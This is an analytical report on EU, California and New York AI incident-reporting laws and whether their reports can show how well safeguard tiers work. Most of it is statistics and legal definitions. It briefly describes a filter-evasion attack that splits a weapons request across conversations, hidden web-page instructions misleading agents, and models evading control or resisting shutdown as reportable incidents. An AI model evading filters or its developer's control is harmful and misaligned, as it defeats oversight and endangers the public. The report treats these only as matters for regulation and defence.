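# Can mandatory AI incident reports show whether safeguard tiers work?

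## Safeguard tiers and the three reporting laws

A *safeguard tier* is a named level of protective measures that a developer applies to an AI model according to its assessed dangerous capabilities. A model that can do little more than summarise documents needs few precautions, while one that could help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous pathogen needs many. Several developers of the most capable models have published policies based on this idea. They test each new model for specified dangerous abilities, and the results determine which protective measures it must have.

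In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under a safeguard tier called AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The tier added filters that check conversations for this kind of weapons work, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic has since rewritten its safeguard policy, but it still uses capability thresholds. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

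OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels named High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, while the version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. The same model therefore had different protections for different users on the same date. *Safeguards in force* are the measures active for a given model, user group and date, which may differ from what the model's nominal tier suggests.

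There is little outcome data on how much harm a tier prevents. Developers choose the measures based on tests before release and their judgement about what those measures will stop. *Calibration* means checking that expectation against the rate of harmful outcomes observed under the tier. Weather forecasters routinely do something similar when they check whether it rained on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects a tier to let through one successful misuse for every ten million requests. An analyst who knew the number of successful misuses and the number of requests could check this.

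Judging whether safeguard tiers work requires a count of bad outcomes. A developer's private logs cover only that company, and companies have little reason to publicize their failures. Mandatory incident reports look more promising because the law requires them, they concern things that went wrong, and reports from competing developers go to the same government office. Such reporting duties already apply in the European Union and California, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027.

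### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of *systemic-risk models*, general-purpose models capable enough to threaten, for example, public health or security across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the rules discussed below, opens with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They wrote that the rules are intended for only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

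Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for general-purpose AI, and where appropriate to national authorities. A *serious incident* is an event that leads to one of the kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49). Article 55(1)(c) sets no deadline in days and requires only that providers report "without undue delay".

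The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers may use to demonstrate compliance. Commitment 9 of its safety chapter grades the deadline by the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
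- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The time limit runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report incidents, but it has not committed to this timetable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and tell the AI Office which measures it has taken.

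The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These older models include the three that the Code's drafters gave as examples of the most advanced on the market (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

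Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate duty to report serious incidents, which is easily confused with the one in Article 55. Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*, which are products and services in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices, whereas Article 55 covers the general-purpose models with systemic risk that these systems may be built on. A hospital's diagnostic tool could fall under Article 73 without containing a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reporting covers Article 73, and its reporting template does not apply to Article 55. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, notes that systemic-risk models have a separate template.

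The dates also differ. In its *AI Act* (2025) notice opening the consultation, the European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. News that Europe has postponed AI incident reporting therefore refers to Article 73.

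The two kinds of report also used to go to different recipients, with Article 73 reports going to national market surveillance authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a guide by the law firm Abreu Advogados to the amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, some providers of high-risk systems, those under the AI Office's exclusive competence, must report directly to that Office. The Office will therefore hold incident reports of both kinds, and anyone using its records will have to count the two kinds separately.

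### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the Act's duties depend on a developer's size, and only large developers must publish a safety framework, for example. But every frontier developer must report incidents.

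The Act requires developers to report any *critical safety incident*, which it defines as an event that meets any of four conditions. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, but it is required to review only developers' reports.

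SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents and required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 kept neither the 72-hour deadline nor the audits. Losing the audits matters more for calibration, because an outside assessor could have recorded how a company's safeguards worked in practice, even in years without a reportable incident.

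New York instead passed a stricter law and then scaled it back. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with the legislature. She signed those changes, a chapter amendment numbered S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same four conditions for a critical safety incident, so descriptions of the Act from before March 2026 are unreliable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

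Reports in New York will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and large frontier developers will each pay a share of its costs. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's and harder to postpone. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its internal investigation open.

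The main terms compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Frontier developers (above 10^26 training operations) | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Who receives reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
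| Start of the duty | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First report | Under the Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | No separate deadline in the Code | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
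| Follow-up | Under the Code: every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Amended report optional | Amended report optional |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only |

If a model escaped its developer's control and someone died as a result, the developer would have three days to report in New York, ten under the Code and fifteen in California. But for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code allows two days, which is less than New York does.

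A developer may send the urgent 24-hour notice to the police or a public safety agency, which need not be the office that collects incident reports. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the urgent one, so a developer might argue that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets New York's law as also requiring a report to the state's office within 72 hours. If the urgent notice did replace the ordinary report, some of the most serious incidents could be missing from the files an analyst would consult.

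The penalties also leave a gap. In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. A young company with a costly model and $400 million in revenue would break the law by not reporting, yet neither statute provides for a fine. The gap may be small in practice, since few companies with modest revenue can afford to train such a model.

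A future federal law could also reduce the number of reports the states receive. Each state allows its office to accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. New York would still require developers to send its office a copy of every federal report when they file the original. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state could stop receiving reports from developers once they switched to a federal channel.

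### What the laws are for

None of the three regimes is designed to calibrate safeguards. California's legislature gave its reasons in the findings that open SB 53. It wrote that timely reports keep public authorities informed of ongoing and emerging risks, so that the government can "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities appear in frontier models. It also cited the need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms. Finding (i) comes closer to measurement: "Incident reporting systems enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence." New York's findings give the same reason for informing the authorities, but mention only the government's ability to "monitor effectively". Both legislatures had in mind models that turn out to be more dangerous than expected, rather than safeguards that turn out to be weaker than expected,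 although the same event might reveal both.

The state laws do mention tiers. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and the measures it applies as a result. The developer decides whether to have tiers and what to put in them. It must comply with its own framework or face the same penalties as for failing to report an incident.

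The European Code requires considerably more. For each systemic risk that the Code specifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These are what this report calls tiers of danger, and the signatory's framework must describe in general terms which safeguards each would require. A signatory must also take information about serious incidents into account when it estimates the probability and severity of a risk, and it must reassess its framework early if incidents suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The opening recital in the Future of Life Institute's edition also mentions the importance of continuously assessing how effective the safeguards are.

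This is a form of calibration, but the developer performs it on its own tiers and largely from its own records. The Code does not commit the AI Office to pooling reports from several companies and comparing the safeguards behind them. Of the three regimes, New York's most explicitly allows for adding such a purpose later. The New York State Senate text lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency, such as "post-critical safety incident information".

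## The data needed to calibrate a safeguard tier

If the AI Office or New York's new office decided to use incident reports for calibration, it would need the same few facts about every event and a measure of how much people used the models involved. Simple statistics show how little a handful of reports can prove.

### The minimum record

To link incidents to a safeguard tier, an analyst needs at least the following.

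| Item | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Event | To know what happened and recognise two reports of the same occurrence |
| Date of the event | To find out which safeguards were active at the time |
| Severity | To avoid counting a death and a brief outage as equals |
| Model version | Because developers update models without changing the product's name |
| Safeguards in force | To assign the event to a tier, or to an exception within it |
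| Whether a safeguard failed or was absent | To separate a filter that missed an attack from one that was switched off |
| Exposure under each tier | To turn a number of events into a rate |

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that incident databases typically record the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. The paper estimates the typical delay and uses it to reconstruct when events occurred. This can correct monthly totals, but it cannot establish which safeguards were active when a particular incident happened. Suppose a model gave out dangerous instructions on 3 March, the developer installed a better filter on 20 March, and the incident report gives only the date it was filed, 1 April. An analyst relying on that date would wrongly attribute the old filter's failure to the new one.

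The difference between a failed safeguard and an absent one matters just as much. If an attacker gets past a filter and causes harm, the developer may have expected too much of the filter. If the same harm occurs because the developer had switched the filter off for trusted customers, it isn't evidence about how well the filter works, though it may show that the developer trusted the wrong customers.

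Analysts also have to decide what counts as one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many among the field's unsolved problems. The choice can greatly change the total. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 individual cases because two of the entries described problems on a mass scale.

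Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that comes close to the minimum record. Reporters enter when the incident began, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and they can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They also enter the model's name and version and any relevant safeguards. The model version field has an asterisk, which usually means a field is compulsory, but the safeguards field doesn't, so reporters could presumably leave it blank. The template includes the number of users the incident affected, but not the number of people who used the system without trouble.

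*Exposure* is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, and most of it is use without trouble. Incident reports are a poor source for this data because a model that never had an incident would generate no reports and therefore no usage figures, even though an analyst would want to include its safe record. Developers would have to report exposure separately, perhaps every month, and break it down by the safeguards in force. For example, if one of the few GPT-6 Astra testers with full cyber access caused an incident, dividing by the requests of all users would greatly understate the incident rate under the testers' looser restrictions.

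### Incident rates

The incident rate is the number of events divided by the exposure:

incident rate = events ÷ exposure

A *model-year* is one model in service for one year. Ten events in 50 model-years give a rate of 0.2 events per model-year.

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which is narrower than total use. Most chatbot requests are about things like recipes and homework, which a weapons filter has no reason to block. Model-years are an even cruder measure, because a model with a hundred users counts the same as one with a hundred million. For a weapons filter, the ideal denominator would be the number of attempts to get help with weapons. But attackers don't identify themselves, and most of their failed attempts go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not draw a conclusion about trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks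 or deepfake scams.

Their main example shows how much the denominator can matter. They estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Anyone who looked only at the count would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to these users.

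The falling rate is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had no independent count of bad responses. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's published figures for its own models, assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly, and multiplied this share by the estimated number of conversations. The improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's own measurements. When the researchers also allowed for uncertainty of roughly a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen was only 58.6%.

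Chance is a further problem when events are rare. The usual way to allow for it is the Poisson model, which gives the probability of seeing k events when the true rate is λ and the exposure is E:

P(k events) = e^(−λE) × (λE)^k ÷ k!

Here λE is the expected number of events. The model assumes that the rate is constant and that events are independent, but these assumptions may not hold for AI. A developer that fixes a weakness lowers the rate partway through the period, and a trick for getting past a filter can cause a cluster of incidents once someone posts it online. Clusters make results from a Poisson model look more certain than they are. The calculation also requires a correct exposure figure and a complete count of events.

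Suppose five models in a tier have each been in service for three years, giving 15 model-years without an incident. If the true rate is λ incidents per model-year, the probability of seeing none is e^(−15λ). At a rate of 0.2, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 0.2 is the 95% upper bound. When there have been no incidents, dividing three by the number of model-years gives this bound, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. The clean record is compatible with one incident every five years for each model. To lower the bound to one incident per hundred model-years, the developer would need 300 model-years without an incident, which would take its five models 60 years.

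Large exposures are much easier to reach when counted in requests than in model-years. The hypothetical developer that expects one successful misuse per ten million requests would need only 30 million requests without a success to support its claim. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to the figures that Mengesha and colleagues used, so it would reach that number very quickly. But it is hard to know that no misuse succeeded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three but warns that finding no harm does not show that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If developers report only a fifth of events, 15 model-years give as much information as three model-years of complete reporting, and the upper bound rises from 0.2 to 1 incident a year.

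### Comparing two tiers

A regulator might settle for knowing whether a higher tier does better than a lower one. The measure for this is the ratio of the two rates:

rate ratio = (events ÷ exposure in the lower tier) ÷ (events ÷ exposure in the higher tier)

A ratio of five means that the lower tier has five times as many incidents for the same amount of use.

To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the analyst assumes that both tiers have the same true rate. The probability that an incident falls in the lower tier is then that tier's share of the total exposure, which is one half if the exposures are equal. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives this result from the Poisson model. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) gives the corresponding formula for the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least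 as extreme as the one observed if the true rates were equal. It cites a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski for the test.

Suppose two tiers have equal exposure and all five known incidents fall in the lower one. The p-value is (1/2)^5, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With four incidents it is (1/2)^4, or about 6%, which is above the threshold. A single incident that a developer failed to report could therefore determine whether the result is statistically significant.

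These p-values are from one-sided tests, which check only whether the lower tier is worse. The higher tier might be worse, for example because attackers concentrate on the most capable models. Allowing for both possibilities doubles the p-values and raises the number of incidents needed from five to six. Unequal exposure can also raise the requirement. If the lower tier accounts for three-quarters of all use, five incidents out of five would fall there by chance 24% of the time. Getting below 5% would take 11 incidents, all in the lower tier.

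Even a significant result may leave the size of the difference uncertain. If exposure is equal and there are five incidents under the lower tier and none under the higher, the 95% lower bound for the rate ratio is about 1.2. The higher tier might therefore have reduced incidents by less than a fifth, even if the developer expected it to stop nearly all of them.

A real difference in incident rates between tiers might have causes other than the safeguards, because the models also differ in capability and in who uses them. Attackers adapt too, so a tier that worked last year may do worse against newer methods.

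### How better monitoring can hide an improvement

The comparison so far assumes that developers report the same share of events in both tiers. The *reporting probability* is the chance that someone detects an event, judges it reportable and reports it. In the following invented example, the two tiers have equal exposure but different reporting probabilities.

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
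| True events | 10 | 2 |
| Reporting probability | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected reports | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The higher tier prevents four-fifths of the incidents, but it generates only a tenth fewer reports. With equal exposure, the ratio of expected reports from the lower tier to those from the higher tier is the true incident ratio multiplied by the ratio of the reporting probabilities, here 5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If the higher tier had cut incidents to a third instead of a fifth, it would generate about three reports for every two from the lower tier, and would look worse.

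More data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With a hundred times the exposure, the analyst could expect 200 reports from one tier and 180 from the other.

If the reporting probabilities were equal, they would cancel out, however low they were. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare successive years, assuming that the biases in their sources remain stable. Moving to a higher safeguard tier is likely to violate that assumption, because higher tiers often add monitoring. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 filters, for example, may reveal attempts at weapons work that would have gone unnoticed before. Sidhu and colleagues recommend more frequent and more detailed monitoring for systems in higher risk classes. This is sensible, but differences in the resulting reports between classes would then reflect differences in monitoring.

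Medical studies give some idea of how large the effect can be. The review *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* compared how often hospitals found blood clots in patients with severe head injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they investigated only for a clinical reason, compared with 15.1% in a study that scanned patients routinely on the seventh day and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. The highest rate is almost four times the lowest, close to the 4.5-fold difference in the invented example. However, the two higher figures come from one study each, and differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study with a similar pattern, in which better audits went together with higher recorded infection rates.

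Cars are a closer parallel, since the technology affects whether its maker hears of a crash. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, which are meant to drive without human supervision once mature. It has a similar requirement for driver-assistance systems, which depend on a human driver. Automated vehicles tend to have many sensors and good data links, so companies can generally report their crashes promptly and in detail, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). Cars with driver assistance often record and transmit less, and NHTSA warns that manufacturers may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

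The bias is probably smaller for the most serious events. A death or a regional power cut attracts attention whether or not an AI developer was monitoring its model. But someone must still connect the event to the model, and a criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack has good reason to hide that use.

### What a high harm threshold does to the counts

Restricting the count to serious harm might therefore make reporting more even between tiers. But it would also leave far fewer events to count.

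A high reporting threshold can exclude most incidents, as NHTSA's first results show. From July 2021 to 15 May 2022, companies reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems under a rule that covered any crash with property damage or injury. No injuries were reported in 108 of them. Only one crash involved serious injuries, so a rule limited to serious injuries would have captured one crash instead of 130.

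With 130 events, the uncertainty due to chance is about 17% in either direction. With one event, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest. An analyst could not use a rate this uncertain to judge whether a new version of the software was safer than the old one.

The same loss affects a comparison of safeguard tiers. Suppose that a higher tier cuts incidents to a fifth, that exposure is equal and that developers report every incident that passes the threshold. With five reported incidents, the test reaches the 5% level only if all five occurred in the lower tier. The chance of this is about 40%, so the test would usually miss the effect. With 13 reported incidents, the chance of a significant result rises to about 84%. But if only one incident in ten were harmful enough to report, 13 reports would require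 about 130 incidents.

A lower threshold means more reports for companies to prepare and officials to read. NHTSA has since dropped some minor crashes from its requirement, mainly those in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one and caused no more than $1,000 in damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that minor collisions were less likely to provide information the agency could act on. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden.

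### Learning from a single failure

NHTSA could give up those reports because it does not use them to calculate rates, even though it expects about 9,600 responses a year. It describes its reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and says the program does not currently support "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. It does not routinely collect the total distance the vehicles travel, although it can ask for mileage when it investigates a specific problem.

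Medical regulators are similarly cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices, many of them mandatory. The agency warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using these reports to estimate how often harm occurs, follow changes over time or compare devices. Its reasons include under-reporting and a lack of data on how often each device is used. For medicines, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reporting rates to classify how common a side effect is.

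These regulators collect the reports anyway because they can learn from individual cases. NHTSA didn't need to know how many miles a company's prototype automated vehicles had driven to act on a crash report about one of them. The report led to a recall of the driving software, and NHTSA then investigated whether the company's remedy was adequate.

AI incident reports could have the same three uses: estimating rates, comparing tiers and finding out how a particular safeguard failed. An analyst needs the total exposure and some idea of the reporting probability to estimate a rate, but only the relative exposure and relative reporting probabilities to compare two tiers. A developer could therefore disclose that 70% of its requests went to models in one tier without revealing the total, which it might regard as a trade secret. Finding out how a safeguard failed requires no exposure data and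 can begin with one case.

Suppose someone obtains instructions for making a weapon by spreading the request over several conversations, which the developer's filter checks separately. One well-documented report would reveal the weakness, so the developer could fix it and competitors could test their own filters for it. The report would also disprove any claim that the filter made such an attack impossible, but not a claim that only one request in ten million succeeds, because one success is compatible with that rate if there were enough requests.

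Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports might help show whether models without certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm. This requires comparing rates of harm, so an analyst must also know how much people use models with and without those safeguards. If 80% of incidents involve models without a certain filter, the filter may be valuable, or those models may account for 80% of all use.

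Studying a single failure requires much more detail than the minimum record contains. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) discuss systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They argue that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools, which public incident databases do not collect. The cause of an incident might be the agent's training, hostile instructions hidden on a web page, or a misunderstanding of the user's request. Each calls for a different remedy, since a stronger filter for web content, for example, would not stop an agent from misreading its task.

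## Which harmful events must be reported

An event enters the official record only if it fits a law's definition of a reportable incident. All three laws define these incidents mainly as harms that have already happened. The clearest exception, found in both state laws, is a condition about models that deceive their developers.

### The four harms in the EU definition

Under the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction in an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Article 3(49) lists four:

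- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report. For other harms, the Act relies mostly on the word "serious", without figures for how ill someone must be or how much property must be lost. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers cannot apply parts of this definition. Developers have no scale for judging when harm to health becomes serious. To recognise a breach of fundamental rights, a company would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach that would appear in its own data.

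Analysts would also learn little about most safeguard tiers from reports about fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment program built on a general-purpose model may break EU equality law by rejecting older applicants, but a report of this would contain no evidence about a filter meant to block weapons work.

The infrastructure category has a different problem, which is that it's unclear what would make a power cut irreversible. If "irreversible" means that service never returns, hardly any outage would qualify. If it means that the consequences can't be undone, most long outages might, since a hospital can't get back the hours when it couldn't treat patients. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 clarifies what counts as a serious incident. The guidance is for providers of high-risk systems, but Article 55 relies on the same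 definition, so the AI Office may well interpret both duties the same way.

The words "directly or indirectly" widen the definition considerably. They cover a program that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to leave a patient untreated, as well as a chatbot that helps a user harm someone. Without the word "indirectly", a developer could argue that most misuse falls outside the definition because a person took the final step. The Act doesn't limit how long the chain of causes may be, so it is unclear whether a general chemistry lesson would count if the user poisoned someone two years later.

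### An incident in a system, a duty on the model's provider

Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 binds the provider of a *model*. The model is the trained program, and the system is the product around it, such as a chatbot with a user interface. The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, does not specify which incidents in someone else's product the model provider must report.

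Suppose a small firm builds a tutoring app on a large developer's model, and the app encourages a pupil to hurt himself. The incident occurred in the app, and the large developer might argue that its model worked normally and the small firm set it up badly. The phrase "directly or indirectly" does not settle this, because it links the incident to the harm, and the dispute is about whether the model is linked to the incident. The best reply to the developer is that models reach people only through systems, so if incidents in systems did not count, Article 55 would leave providers with almost nothing to report.

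The Code of Practice largely avoids the dispute by basing the duty to report on whether the signatory's model was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute, reports must identify the model, give evidence of its involvement and describe the chain of events. A signatory would therefore have to report the tutoring incident if it had good reason to suspect that its model contributed. It must also check sources beyond its own logs, such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell the firms that build on its model how to report incidents.

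However, the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, although Article 3(49) does not mention such breaches. The drafters may have regarded weight theft as a serious incident in itself, or the deadline may apply only when a theft also leads to one of the four harms. A signatory would be wise to report any weight theft, while a company that has not signed could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

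The 2026 Digital Omnibus reduces the mismatch between model and system for some companies. The published text gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This authority also covers AI systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in these two categories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office then passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

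A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model is the provider of an AI system, so it can't avoid reporting by arguing that the tool failed and the model did not. Under the Article 73 rules that Article 75(1a) applies, it must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". As the model's provider, it might also have to report under Article 55, so the AI Office could receive two reports of one event.

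Article 75(1a) has several gaps. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it runs on a powerful model, so the new rule would miss most cases of weapons advice. The AI Office's authority over systems built on a company's own model also has exceptions, including AI in medical devices and AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure. If a different company built the recruitment tool, that company would report to a national authority, which must then notify the Commission. Article 75(1a) will also have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

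### Death, injury or catastrophe in the state laws

Three of the four conditions for a critical safety incident in California require harm. In the statute's wording, from AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
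- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording for all three. Both laws define a *catastrophic risk* by the scale of the possible harm and by what the model does. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities with the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

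- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would exceed the threshold of 50. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

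Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer might argue that the weapons instructions its chatbot gave to a terrorist were already in a chemistry textbook. If that argument succeeded, even an attack that killed hundreds might not be reportable.

It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialised. On the narrow reading, the catastrophe itself must happen, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. On the broad reading, the threshold describes only what could have happened, and any actual harm is enough. Suppose a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attack injured only one person. Only the broad reading would require a report. The narrow reading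 seems more natural, because a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised when one person is hurt. But the reporting condition refers to "harm" and sets no minimum of its own.

The other two harm-based conditions have much lower thresholds. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one bodily injury, whether or not the injury is serious. Neither law defines "loss of control", though. An agent that resists being switched off would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether the term covers one that misreads an instruction and does something dangerous before anyone notices.

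Weight theft must also lead to death or bodily injury, so a theft that causes only financial loss is not reportable under this condition. Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53 as including property damage here, but the wording they quote resembles a separate definition in the Act's whistleblower protections, which does count property loss. The developer's duty to report depends on the narrower definition.

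### How certain the developer must be

California requires developers to report an incident after they have "discovered" it, but doesn't define "discovered". In New York, "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March. In May, police arrest a man for poisoning someone and find that he used an unidentified AI model that closely resembles the stolen one. The developer cannot yet prove the model is its own. In New York, the developer would probably have to report, because the similarity gives it good reason to believe that the theft resulted in an injury. In California, it could argue that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered an incident.

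New York's rule requires less certainty but leaves the harm requirement unchanged. If the same developer had learned only about the theft, it might reasonably fear that someone would later be injured, but that differs from believing that a critical safety incident had already occurred.

Under its rule, New York should receive reports that California misses, but some will concern events that turn out not to qualify. Because developers don't have to amend their reports, an analyst may never learn which ones those were.

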